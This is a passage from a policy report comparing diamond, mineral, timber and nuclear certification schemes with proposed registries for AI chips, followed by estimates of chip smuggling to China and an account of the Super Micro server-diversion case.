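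Global Witness left the scheme the following month, citing its failures over Zimbabwe, Côte d'Ivoire and Venezuela. The group's 1998 report on Angola had helped to start the campaign against conflict diamonds. *Real care is rare* (2019), by the research institute IPIS, describes reported problems in six diamond-mining countries that fell outside the scheme's scope, from environmental damage to serious violence by security forces.

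Members used their strongest penalty, suspension, against the Central African Republic in 2013, after a rebel coalition seized power. In the next year, smugglers took 140,000 carats into the Democratic Republic of the Congo for sale on international markets, according to International Relations Review's *The Central African Republic* (2025). The suspension closed the legal route, but there were still diamonds to mine and diggers who needed an income. Members have since lifted the suspension.

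### Replies from defenders

Defenders say that critics expect too much from a trade certificate. Smillie, an early campaigner against conflict diamonds and hardly a friend of the industry, thought after two years that the scheme was working "perhaps better than imagined" (*The Kimberley Process Certification Scheme for Rough Diamonds*, 2005). Van Bockstael, writing for the World Diamond Council in *Although False KP Certificates Are Rare, Industry Caution Is Still Recommended*, says that false certificates are rare, although the trade gets alerts about them several times a year. That is believable, but smugglers don't need to forge a certificate if they can get a genuine one for a falsely declared parcel.

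A better defence is that the scheme can work without stopping all smuggling. If a rebel group has to sell its diamonds at a steep discount because they lack papers, it can buy fewer weapons. If the discount were 40%, for example, $10 million of stones would bring in $6 million. Binzel and colleagues cite a related argument from research on Sierra Leone that strict enforcement may matter less than whether governments can keep rebels from profiting, by formal or informal means. Some violations, such as a dealer cheating on export tax, don't finance a war.

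This reply answers much of the evidence about sloppy records. It helps less with Côte d'Ivoire, where rebels controlled the mines, and it doesn't address Marange.

India, the world's largest importer of uncut diamonds, defended the scheme at the UN in November 2026. Its ambassador said the scheme had curbed the trade in conflict diamonds while keeping legitimate trade open, and warned against standards that become disguised trade barriers for developing countries, according to IANS's *World's largest importer of uncut diamonds, India at UN projects way* (2026). Poorer producers have reason to worry about such standards, since more than a million people dig for diamonds by hand and few of them could pay for elaborate paperwork.

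### A definition that members cannot change

The definition of conflict diamonds still covers only those used by rebels and their allies. Beevor (2024), in *A blunt tool for a delicate task*, calls it a product of its time. Members have tried for years to widen it, and they seem to have come closest at their annual plenary in Dubai in November 2025.

African producers proposed a new text that, according to Jeweller (2025), covered militias, mercenaries, criminal networks, private military companies and other non-state groups. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Switzerland and Ukraine wanted it to cover state forces too. The producers replied that this would go beyond the scheme's purpose and politicise it, according to IDEX Online's *Sunk* (2025). After five days the members had agreed on nothing, for the third year in a row.

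The consensus rule therefore blocked even a change that both sides preferred to the existing definition. Feriel Zerouki, the World Diamond Council's president, had warned the meeting about this. Jewellery Monthly's *Kimberley Process Urged to Adopt Expanded Definition of Conflict Diamonds* (2025) reports that her speech accused potential vetoers of knowingly setting "impossible requirements" so that the reform would fail. EEAS's *Kimberley Process* (2025) gives the EU's view that diamonds must never fund conflict of any kind. Both positions are defensible, but the deadlock left villagers threatened by militias no better off.

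JCK's *Kimberley Process Meeting Ends With “Everybody Frustrated”* (2025) reports that members also left Dubai without a chair for 2026. India took the job only in late December 2025. The next plenary, in New Delhi, ended on 4 December 2026 with four administrative decisions, none of which changed the definition. They set a budget and a three-year funding mechanism for the secretariat, chose Armenia as the 2028 chair, and provided for continuity when there is no vice-chair.

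The funding is an improvement for the Kimberley Process, which ran for two decades without permanent staff and set up a permanent secretariat, in Botswana, only in 2024. The Kimberley Process says it also produced a trial version of a blockchain-based certificate that year. A digital certificate should be harder to forge than a paper one, but it will still be wrong if an exporter enters a false origin.

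Russia's invasion of Ukraine made the question of state violence especially awkward for the Kimberley Process, because Russia is one of the world's largest diamond producers and has a veto. For three years Russia objected to any discussion of the war within the scheme, so the EU and the other G7 countries banned Russian diamonds themselves (Meirovich, 2024, *EU Blasts KP Chair’s Comments, Plenary’s Lack of Progress*). As a result, a Russian diamond can have a valid Kimberley certificate and still be illegal to import into Belgium.

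The G7 banned direct imports of Russian diamonds in January 2024, and two months later governments began extending the ban to Russian stones polished in other countries. To enforce the extension, they needed to know the origin of stones in mixed parcels and which rough diamond each gem was cut from. Kimberley certificates do not preserve this information, so the G7 planned a traceability system that would verify the origin of rough diamonds on entry, initially in Antwerp, and track them through cutting and polishing.

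African producers objected to the cost and delay of sending stones through Antwerp. The EU postponed compulsory tracing from September 2024 to March 2025, and then to January 2026. In the meantime, importers had to provide documents proving that their stones were not Russian, so enforcement depended heavily on the sellers' paperwork. Even a small group of rich countries that agreed on the goal found it hard to add tracing to a trade that had never kept the necessary records.

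### What one case can establish

The Kimberley Process is good evidence that states can set up a certification scheme quickly and get nearly every producer to join. It went from its first meeting to its first certificates in less than three years, without a treaty, because a country that stayed out would lose its legal customers. It is also good evidence that a definition agreed by consensus is very hard to change once a powerful member benefits from it.

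The Kimberley Process's effect on war is much less certain. The scheme began everywhere at about the same time, just as several wars were ending, and nobody can observe what would have happened in those years without it. Even the careful comparison by Binzel and colleagues cannot fully separate the effect of certificates from the effects of sanctions, peace deals and military defeats.

Perhaps the controls leaked because members checked one another too leniently, and independent auditors would have done better. Or perhaps no auditor could have kept track of unmarked stones that a digger can hide in his mouth and a dealer can mix with thousands of others. Supervision has been lax and the stones are unusually hard to track, so the diamond case alone cannot show how much each problem contributed to the failure.

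## Minerals, timber and nuclear material: which features make certification work

Three other certification schemes can help distinguish the effects of lax supervision from those of untraceable goods. In central Africa, an industry programme puts numbered tags on bags of ore. The European Union accepts government licences for timber. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends its own inspectors to measure nuclear material.

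### Tags on bags of ore

Tin, tantalum and tungsten, often called the 3T metals, come partly from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups have taxed or controlled mines for decades. Tantalum comes from coltan ore and goes into small electronic parts in phones, cars and servers. Congo and neighbouring Rwanda account for around 60% of the world's mined tantalum, according to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at 'unprecedented levels', UN says*.

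The main tagging programme, ITSCI, began in 2010. At a participating mine, a government agent seals each bag of ore, attaches a numbered tag and records the weight. If a trader later cleans or combines the ore, the new bag gets a second tag, and the records link the two numbers. The exporter can then show a smelter a chain of custody back to the mine. ITSCI (2026) says that it does not certify minerals and that buyers remain responsible for their own checks, but the tag is probably the best evidence many buyers have.

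The tag number identifies only the bag, so anyone with spare tags can fill a bag with ore from somewhere else. Spare tags seem to be easy to get. Since April 2024, the rebel group M23 has held the Congolese mines around Rubaya, which supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. According to Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), four traders who sold smuggled Rubaya coltan to ITSCI members said it received ITSCI tags. Another smuggler said he could call the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed.

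ITSCI replies that agents receive tags every two weeks, in quantities based on an estimate of what each mine could produce. Both accounts could be partly true. If the estimate is too high, the agent will have spare tags every two weeks and could sell them to smugglers.

UN experts estimated that smugglers took 120 tonnes of coltan a month from Rubaya to Rwanda between May and December 2024, or about 960 tonnes in all. ITSCI doubts this because the tantalum ore it tagged that year rose by only 300 tonnes. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already heavy before M23 arrived, and that some coltan probably left Rwanda without tags. The dispute is hard to settle because Rwanda does not publish production figures for each mine, and ITSCI keeps its own mine-level figures confidential.

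A laboratory test that Germany paid to develop could help by using ore's chemical composition to identify where it came from. Rwanda questioned the test's reliability and has repeatedly refused it, according to an expert who spoke to Global Witness, so nobody has ever used it for its purpose. Rwanda has a financial reason to refuse, because it taxes mineral exports at 5%, and coltan has been its second-largest export earner since 2023, after gold. Global Witness also reports that smugglers pay the Rwandan government $3 a kilogram, on top of the $4 they pay M23.

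Exporters can also change schemes. ITSCI has suspended several exporters since 2024, and at least two of them now work with a rival, Better Mining, which does not publish its members' names. Better Mining denies having tagged conflict coltan. ITSCI recorded 6,646 of the 13,295 tonnes of 3T minerals that Rwanda officially exported in 2025, about half. Tagging schemes get much of their income from the companies whose minerals they tag, so a scheme that suspends an exporter may lose money to a more lenient one. A chip agreement with several competing registries would have the same problem unless a suspension by one applied in all of them.

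Rwanda's neighbours have been somewhat tougher than the members of the Kimberley Process, where one member's objection can block a decision. In August 2025 a regional body, the International Conference on the Great Lakes Region, set up a commission to investigate mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda since 2022. It did so over Rwanda's objections, according to the UN's *Midterm report of the Group of Experts* (2025) on the DRC.

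### The American disclosure rule

The United States regulated the buyers of the same minerals. Under the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, companies listed on American stock exchanges must report each year on any tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold necessary to their products. They must first make a reasonable inquiry into the metal's country of origin. If it may have come from Congo or an adjoining country, they must investigate its source and chain of custody.

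The audit requirement is weak. In 2014 a US appeals court held that the government could not force companies to declare that their products had not been found conflict-free. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which administers the rule, have since told companies that they need an independent audit only if they choose to call a product "DRC conflict free". In 2016 GAO found that Congress lacked information on whether even these audits were accurate. Companies that skip the investigation have also had some relief from enforcement since 2017, and Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026) confirms that this relief still applied in 2026.

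About 1,000 companies filed reports in 2023. Of those that investigated further, an estimated 62% said they could not determine where their minerals came from, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals* (2024). The law allows this answer, which gives companies little reason to pay to find out. A chip rule would fail in the same way if it let exporters say they don't know who their customers' customers are.

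The rule was meant to reduce violence by cutting off rebels' income. GAO compared the Congolese territories that the rule was most likely to affect with others nearby, from 2004 to 2022, allowing for mineral prices, rainfall and earlier fighting. It found no fall in violence. In the average affected territory with gold mines, the chance of at least one violent event in a given month rose by between 43% and 95%. Territories with 3T mines had no similar rise.

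Comparing gold with the 3T metals is useful because the law, the region and most of the armed groups were the same. Gold is worth over $100,000 a kilogram, anyone can melt it, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the American rule does not cover. Coltan is worth around $100 a kilogram, and it leaves the mine with other rock that can help to identify its origin. Armed groups apparently moved to gold because it was easier to carry and harder to trace. A survey of 829 mines between 2021 and 2023 found armed interference at 55% of the gold sites and 35% of the 3T sites.

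*More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) found that the law had backfired through 2015, especially around gold mines. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) also reports that conflict spread to gold areas, and it found no measurable effect around 3T mines. This second study covers the same years as GAO's and has nearly the same findings, so it may not be independent confirmation.

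The evidence on 3T mines is more mixed. GAO cites a 2024 study by Baik and colleagues which found that, after companies began filing, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of 3T mines. ITSCI's *2025 annual report* (2026) describes preliminary work by a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, who found that violence fell by 60% in ITSCI-monitored areas between 2012 and 2022. But monitors can work only where it is reasonably safe, so violence there may have been falling anyway.

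Another weakness of all these estimates is that some of the harm attributed to the American law may have come from a mining ban imposed by Congo's president. The ban covered three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011, starting just after the law passed, and GAO counted those provinces among the places most affected by the law.

### Timber licences

The European Union's timber scheme, known as FLEGT (Forest Law Enforcement, Governance and Trade), dates from 2003. Under an agreement with the EU, a timber-producing country sets out what counts as legal logging and builds a system to track wood from stump to port. Once both sides accept the system, the country issues a licence for each shipment to the EU, and European customs refuse any of its timber that arrives without one. Importers of licensed timber do not have to investigate its legality themselves.

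The timber licensing scheme's audits are stricter on paper than those of the Kimberley Process. Indonesia, the first country to issue licences, uses accredited private firms to audit loggers and sawmills. Local campaign groups can inspect and complain, and an outside evaluator periodically reviews the system. But the companies pay the firms that audit them, as the plants in Gujarat did before the auditing experiment there.

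Wood is also hard to follow through a sawmill. A log's numbered tag cannot stay with every plank cut from it, so auditors compare the volume of logs going in with the volume of planks coming out. Suppose a mill buys 10,000 cubic metres of legal logs and turns 45% of the wood into planks, or 4,500 cubic metres. If the auditor accepts 50% as a normal yield, the mill can sell 5,000 cubic metres with papers. The extra 500 can come from about 1,100 cubic metres of illegal logs.

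The EU's timber licensing scheme has been very slow. Indonesia issued the first licences in November 2016, thirteen years after the EU adopted the plan. Ghana, the second country to issue them, signed its agreement in 2009 but did not start until 2025. The Kimberley Process took less than three years to cover nearly the whole diamond trade, mostly because it did not require members to prove that their controls worked before they joined.

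A 2021 European Commission review found that the agreements had improved forest laws and public consultation in some countries, but found little evidence that they had reduced illegal logging. One episode suggests that the European market gives the EU influence. In early 2020 Indonesia's trade ministry dropped the requirement for legality documents on timber exports, then restored it within months after warnings that licensed trade with Europe was at risk. But a logger who cannot get papers for Europe can still sell to buyers elsewhere, who may be less demanding.

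### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. As in the other schemes, each state first reports on itself, describing its facilities to the agency and declaring the material they hold, receive and ship. The agency's own inspectors then visit to compare the plant's books with the state's reports, weigh containers and take samples. They leave seals and cameras behind to detect any movement of material between visits.

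At each stocktake, the inspectors work out how much material is missing:

unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The agency tries to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. If the material could go into a weapon without much further processing, the agency aims to detect a loss within about a month.

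How accurately inspectors can account for nuclear material depends on its form. A large plant that extracts plutonium from used fuel might handle 8,000 kilograms a year, mostly dissolved in acid. If its measurements are accurate to 1%, a yearly balance could be wrong by 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, even if nothing had been stolen. At such plants the agency has to rely heavily on cameras, seals and more frequent balances. At an ordinary power station, the fuel comes in large numbered assemblies that inspectors can count.

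Chips, like the fuel assemblies, can be counted one by one. If a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000, sells 500 and scraps 100, it should have 11,400 at the end. If inspectors find 11,380, 20 are missing, and measurement error cannot explain the difference. An honest operator might have 20 chips away for repair, so the register would need a category for those.

This accounting seems to have worked well for declared material, though some diversions may have gone unnoticed. It failed in Iraq because Iraq had not declared its weapons work. Through the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared fuel where it should be. The rules generally limited them to agreed points in declared facilities. Elsewhere at Tuwaitha, and at sites they never visited, Iraq was developing ways to enrich uranium for a bomb. Inspectors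 discovered the scale of the programme only in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council ordered it to open its sites.

The reforms that followed were mostly meant to find undeclared work. Inspectors began wiping surfaces with cotton cloths, because enrichment and plutonium extraction leave microscopic particles that a laboratory can identify. The agency also began using satellite images and intelligence from member states. An additional protocol, agreed in 1997 and now in force in about 140 states, requires declarations about uranium mines, research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. It lets inspectors visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice. In 1992 the main exporting countries agreed to sell nuclear fuel and reactors only to states that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material.

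The agency soon used the new methods to detect a false declaration. In 1992 North Korea said it had extracted only about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. North Korea then refused to let inspectors see two suspected waste sites. Detection did not stop the programme, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

The agency still misses things. Syria built what was very probably a reactor, and the agency did not know about it until Israel bombed it in 2007. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation, and inspectors could no longer verify about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched close to weapons grade.

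For a state that has only the basic agreement, the IAEA concludes only that declared material has stayed in peaceful use. For the somewhat more than 70 states that also have the additional protocol and have passed a longer evaluation, it also concludes that it has found no sign of undeclared material. A chip certificate could easily make the same distinction between confirming the use of declared chips and finding no sign of undeclared ones.

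### Six goods compared

The table compares the four certified goods with AI chips and training compute. The values per kilogram are rough, and weapons-grade material has no lawful market price.

| Feature | Diamonds | 3T minerals | Timber | Nuclear material | AI chips | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Over a million diggers, plus large mines | Well over 100,000 diggers in eastern Congo alone | Many thousands of loggers | Enrichment or plutonium plants in roughly 15 countries | A few dozen advanced plants at most; TSMC dominant | Anyone with enough chips |
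| Identity that cannot move to another item | None once mixed | Weak: the tag is on the bag | Weak: lost at the sawmill | Strong for fuel assemblies, weaker for liquids and powders | Fairly strong: a number on each chip, and keys inside newer ones | None |
| Mixing or transforming | Easy | Easy, and smelting removes the evidence | Easy | Possible, but leaves chemical traces | Hard without destroying the chip | Easy to split and relabel |
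| Value per kilogram | About $560,000 | Around $100 for coltan | About $1 | A few thousand dollars for reactor fuel | About $25,000 | No weight |
| Refusal to trade without certification | Most buyers | Some buyers | EU buyers | Most sellers | Sellers under US rules; few buyers | Some cloud companies |
| Dependence on the maker after sale | None | None | None | Often, for fuel | Some, for software and repairs | High for cloud customers, low for chip owners |
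| Gain from lying | High for smugglers | High for rebels, traders and some states | High for illegal loggers | Enormous for a few states, low for most | High for buyers under an embargo and their suppliers | High for a developer over a limit |
| Who checks | Other members | Industry schemes and optional audits | Private auditors and outside evaluators | International inspectors | No international body | No international body |

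Chips resemble nuclear fuel more than diamonds in the features that help inspectors count declared goods. Undeclared chips are harder to find than undeclared nuclear material, however, because they leave no chemical trace. Training compute has almost none of the features that help with either task, so most proposals start by counting the hardware.

### The figures for chips

The entry on producers is based mainly on TSMC's dominance of advanced wafers and packaging. Other steps are also concentrated, with three companies making almost all of the fast memory and one, ASML in the Netherlands, making all the extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuits. A registry that included Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, the Netherlands and the United States could cover nearly every leading chip from the day it was made. The main gap would be China, though Huawei's output is probably still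 less than 4% of Nvidia's.

A chip's serial number needs to be inside the silicon, because a number on the board can be separated from the processor. Chinese workshops have moved the processors from gaming graphics cards onto new boards that fit better into servers, so an inspector who reads the number on a board may be looking at a different processor from the one it was assigned to.

An H100 on a plug-in card weighs about 1.2 kilograms and, at $30,000, is worth $25,000 a kilogram. A smuggler could carry $1 million worth, about 33 cards weighing 40 kilograms, in the boot of a car. The same value in rough diamonds would weigh less than 2 kilograms.

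But 33 chips are of little use for training a leading model, while a single parcel of diamonds can buy rifles. Ten thousand H100 cards would weigh 12 tonnes without servers. Newer products are harder to move. Nvidia's GB200 rack, for example, holds 72 processors, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and needs liquid cooling. Smugglers can still bring chips in a few at a time and assemble them later, so the weight makes smuggling more work but doesn't prevent it.

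For AI chips, power use is the closest equivalent to the particles that nuclear inspectors collect on cloth wipes. Ten thousand H100s need roughly 15 megawatts, including the rest of their servers and the cooling. Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a building that uses this much power, but not what is inside it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from weather modelling or other heavy computing, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

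Chips have a shorter service life than any of the other goods, which makes certification easier. A diamond lasts indefinitely, and plutonium takes 24,000 years to lose half its radioactivity, but the big cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years. Undeclared chips therefore become less important, especially while the total is growing fast. If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, the chips made before a registry began would supply at most an eighth of the total after three years. A scheme that started with an incomplete list could become reasonably complete over time, provided it counted every new chip.

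Chip makers have only limited influence after the sale. Owners want software updates, repairs and replacement parts, but an H100 with working software will keep running without any further contact with Nvidia. The operators of many nuclear power stations, by contrast, have to buy new fuel every year or two from one of a few suppliers.

Chip certification also cannot rely on buyers to reject uncertified goods. A jeweller may reject a stone without papers because customers could object. A Chinese laboratory that cannot lawfully buy the best chips has no customers who would object, and it may be able to get those chips only because they lack papers. The pressure to certify therefore has to come from sellers, as it does for reactors and nuclear fuel.

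### Chips and uranium

Sastry and colleagues argue that chips are easy to detect, withhold and count, and devote an appendix to comparing computing power with uranium. Nuclear material has similar advantages because making it requires expensive plants that few countries have.

Samar Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, accepts much of this in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* but lists where the comparison fails. Radiation detectors at a border can find nuclear material, but no such detector exists for chips. Governments took decades to build the nuclear system, and AI is moving faster. A trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, so finding the chips afterwards may be too late.

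An undeclared training cluster is easier for inspectors to find than enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb, because it is so much larger. The uranium would take up about a litre and a half, while the cluster would consist of tonnes of equipment and need a large power supply.

Timing is a harder problem for chip inspectors than for nuclear inspectors. Recovering stolen uranium removes the danger, but a cluster that leaves the register for three months can finish training a model before it returns. Chip inspectors would therefore need deadlines measured in weeks, like the IAEA's for plutonium, even though chips are closer to ordinary industrial equipment.

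Ansari borrows an idea from nuclear safeguards that seems sound: chips do not have to be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence. A government laboratory could probably open one chip and extract its secrets, but doing this to thousands would be very expensive, and random inspections might find some of the damaged ones. A more serious danger is that a government could introduce a hidden flaw during design or manufacturing, because every chip in the batch would then have it.

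### Other explanations for the pattern

Nuclear safeguards have the strongest record of the four schemes. The goods they cover have several helpful features, but the safeguards also have the strongest inspectors and the most political support. The IAEA spends well over €100 million a year on them because governments fear nuclear weapons much more than illegal timber.

The best evidence for stronger inspectors comes from the Gujarat experiment, where changing only the auditors' terms cut false reports by about 80%. The cases of Iraq and North Korea also support this. Uranium's physical properties did not change between 1990 and 1992, but inspection methods improved, and inspectors caught a lie that the older system would probably have missed.

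Political will explains much of what happened in Rwanda. Smugglers cannot easily fake the chemical identity of ore, and a test for it exists, but the government refuses to use the test. A physical feature does not help certification if the state with the most to hide can forbid inspectors to examine it. China could similarly block a chip scheme's location checks by ordering data centres not to respond to them.

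Gold is the best evidence that the type of good also affects whether certification works. The same American law covered gold and the 3T metals in the same Congolese provinces, so differences in US political will can hardly explain why armed groups moved towards gold. The comparison is still imperfect, because tagging programmes covered far more 3T mines than gold mines, and most of the gold went to buyers outside the law's reach.

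The explanations also overlap, because political will helped create the features that now make inspection easier. Enrichment plants are rare partly because governments worked to keep them rare, and advanced chip factories are concentrated partly because the Netherlands, under American pressure, does not let ASML sell its best machines to China.

Four cases are too few to separate the effects of the eight features in the table. Even if each feature were simply present or absent, there would be 256 possible combinations, and the cases cover four at most. The one strong scheme also differs from the others in almost every row, including who does the checking. It would be reasonable to design a chip scheme on the assumption that both the goods and the inspectors matter, but the historical record does not justify a numerical estimate of how well it would work.

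### How long manufacturing will stay concentrated

Chips' advantage over diamonds depends mostly on there being so few factories, which may not last. Ansari argues that hardware-based controls have to be in place before advanced manufacturing spreads to countries that would not require them. The opportunity closes around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and around 2036 in an optimistic one. It is also closing because developers are learning to train models across scattered sites and better algorithms need less computing power.

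The strongest controls do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that building limits or meters into chips would take 18 months to four years, and that replacing enough of the world's chips would take about four more years. If work began in January 2027, the controls would become widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. In the pessimistic scenario, they would arrive too late even if everything went well.

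The dates are scenarios, and Ansari's description of the industry's concentration is from 2023. On the most recent figures, the industry has stayed more concentrated than critics expected. Huawei is still far behind Nvidia in total output, largely because Chinese factories lack EUV machines and the best memory. By late 2025 a Chinese team had reportedly built a prototype EUV machine, but it had not yet produced working chips, and the government's target for doing so was 2028. New TSMC factories in Arizona and Japan spread production without weakening a registry, since the United States and Japan would probably both be members.

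A registry could also start well before the more ambitious hardware is ready. Ansari rates a chip registry as achievable in the near term because it needs engineering and cooperation but no new science. The registry's start date matters more than the date for metering, because each year of complete factory records reduces the share of chips with an unknown history.

Excluding a country from a certification scheme may shorten the time for which the scheme works. Ansari cites a game-theory model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict export controls push the excluded country to develop its own industry faster, while lax ones lead to constant evasion. A certification scheme that barred chip sales to non-members would create the same incentive to build a domestic industry. Offering China a realistic way to join might keep the chip industry concentrated for longer, but it would also mean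 selling China chips that the United States currently wants to withhold.

How much erosion is too much depends on the purpose. A rival with 4% of Nvidia's output is not much of a threat if the aim is to keep a lead over China, but 4% may already be too much if the aim is to make sure that nobody secretly trains a model above a fixed size. If Nvidia produced the equivalent of 10 million H100s in a year, 4% would be 400,000. At a third of their rated 16-bit speed, those chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about nine days, and a registry that did not cover China's factories would have no record of them.

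## Observed smuggling: how declarations and inspections of AI chips have failed

Chips are easier to count than diamonds, but US export controls have so far made little use of this advantage. They rely mostly on what buyers and sellers say about who will use the chips, with occasional inspections. This makes them the closest test so far of certifying chips by declaration, and hundreds of thousands of chips have probably reached China despite them.

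### Estimating the total

Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025. The figure is a weighted average of two estimates, one of chips leaving the lawful supply chain and one of chips reaching users in China.

For its estimate from the exporting end, Epoch AI listed the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists had described in 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. These cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this figure because some allegations may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

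Most of the uncertainty comes from scaling up the reported cases to estimate total smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and reporters have found about 25% of the smuggling, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80% (one of its notes puts the upper limit at 60%). If 200,000 of the listed H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 250,000 if that was 80% of the smuggling and 2 million if it was 10%.

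Two cases also make up 89% of the list's total. Servers that prosecutors say a group linked to Super Micro diverted account for 141,000 H100-equivalents, and chips that seem to be missing from a Singaporean company called Megaspeed account for 111,000. No court had ruled on either case when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. The only figure Epoch AI attributes to a plea agreement is 1,776 H100s in a Texas case, less than 1% of the total.

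At the Chinese end, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Journalists can find these dealers because they advertise and selling the chips is legal inside China. Epoch AI then added an allowance for chips that bypass dealers, which it thinks are a minority. The median estimate was 700,000, with a 90% interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million.

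The combined interval, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is narrower than the one for dealers alone. Averaging two estimates reduces uncertainty if their errors are unrelated, but these two draw on much of the same journalism and share five cases, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) announced a working paper by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, who put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. Part of their evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS (2025) called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later estimated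 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI arrived at a higher figure for the same two years, partly because it counted somewhat more chips and partly because it assumed that more of them were newer, faster models.

The estimates from CNAS, Zakaria and Epoch AI are not independent, so their similar size is less reassuring than it looks. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method for counting dealers' sales.

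Customs records provide a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A scheme with double declarations would look for this kind of mismatch, which emerged without on-site inspections. Importers in China have little reason to hide the servers from Chinese customs, since owning them is legal there.

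The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it. The figures cover servers generally, and two customs offices can record goods in transit differently. The method also works only while China publishes honest import figures. China could stop publishing them if other governments began using them to punish companies.

### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against three men associated with Super Micro, the Californian server builder. Yih-Shyan Liaw is a co-founder and was on its board, Ruei-Tsang Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. False papers named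 the company as the end user, but the group allegedly sent many of the servers on to China. Prosecutors specify an amount only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China.

The buyer's declaration that it would use the servers itself failed as a safeguard. Super Micro also audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, but prosecutors say the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. The real servers had already left for China. The group allegedly reused some of the replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department.

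These checks were strict by the standards of the Kimberley Process, because in both cases someone from outside the buyer's company went to the declared address to look at the goods. But matching labels to a list shows only that objects with the right labels are present. A boxed server in a warehouse, unlike one running in a data centre, performs no computation that could show it is real.

Inspectors could have made a simpler check by asking whether the buyer had arranged enough power to run the chips. The indictment, as Epoch AI quotes it, alleges that the buyer "did not have the capacity to store or use" the quantities it was buying, which Epoch AI puts at about 80,000 chips. Even if they had all been H100s, running them would have taken roughly 120 megawatts, including the rest of the servers and the cooling. A buyer can explain chips sitting in a warehouse by saying that its data centre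 isn't ready, but it is much harder to explain why nobody has arranged a power supply of that size.

Inspectors also had some warning. In written testimony to a House committee, the policy analyst Gregory Allen described an investigation by the news site The Information in December 2024, eight months before Super Micro's audit. It found that smugglers were already passing off other machines as the servers they had sent to China. DigiTimes also reports an allegation that one defendant coordinated with a "friendly" auditor to avoid scrutiny. If true, the audited party could influence who did the audit, which is the weakness the Gujarat experiment tried to remove.

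When it announced the charges, the Justice Department did not explain what first raised suspicion. Its evidence includes encrypted messages and surveillance footage of two men preparing the replicas. The Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer well before the charges became public, so its inspectors may already have doubted the papers when they visited.

On 8 October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The indictment accuses him of helping to stage the replicas in December 2025 and of lying to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* adds that the plea was part of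 an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether he will cooperate.

Sun's guilty plea establishes only his own guilt, not what Liaw did or that all $2.5 billion of servers went to China. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026), and his trial will not start until March 2027 (Rubenfeld, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, 2026). Chang remains a fugitive.

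Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, as the company notes in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026). In August it said that, after an internal investigation, it had dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy or its code of conduct. Fortune (2026) reports that the company has also received subpoenas from a grand jury and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

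### Insiders in Taiwan

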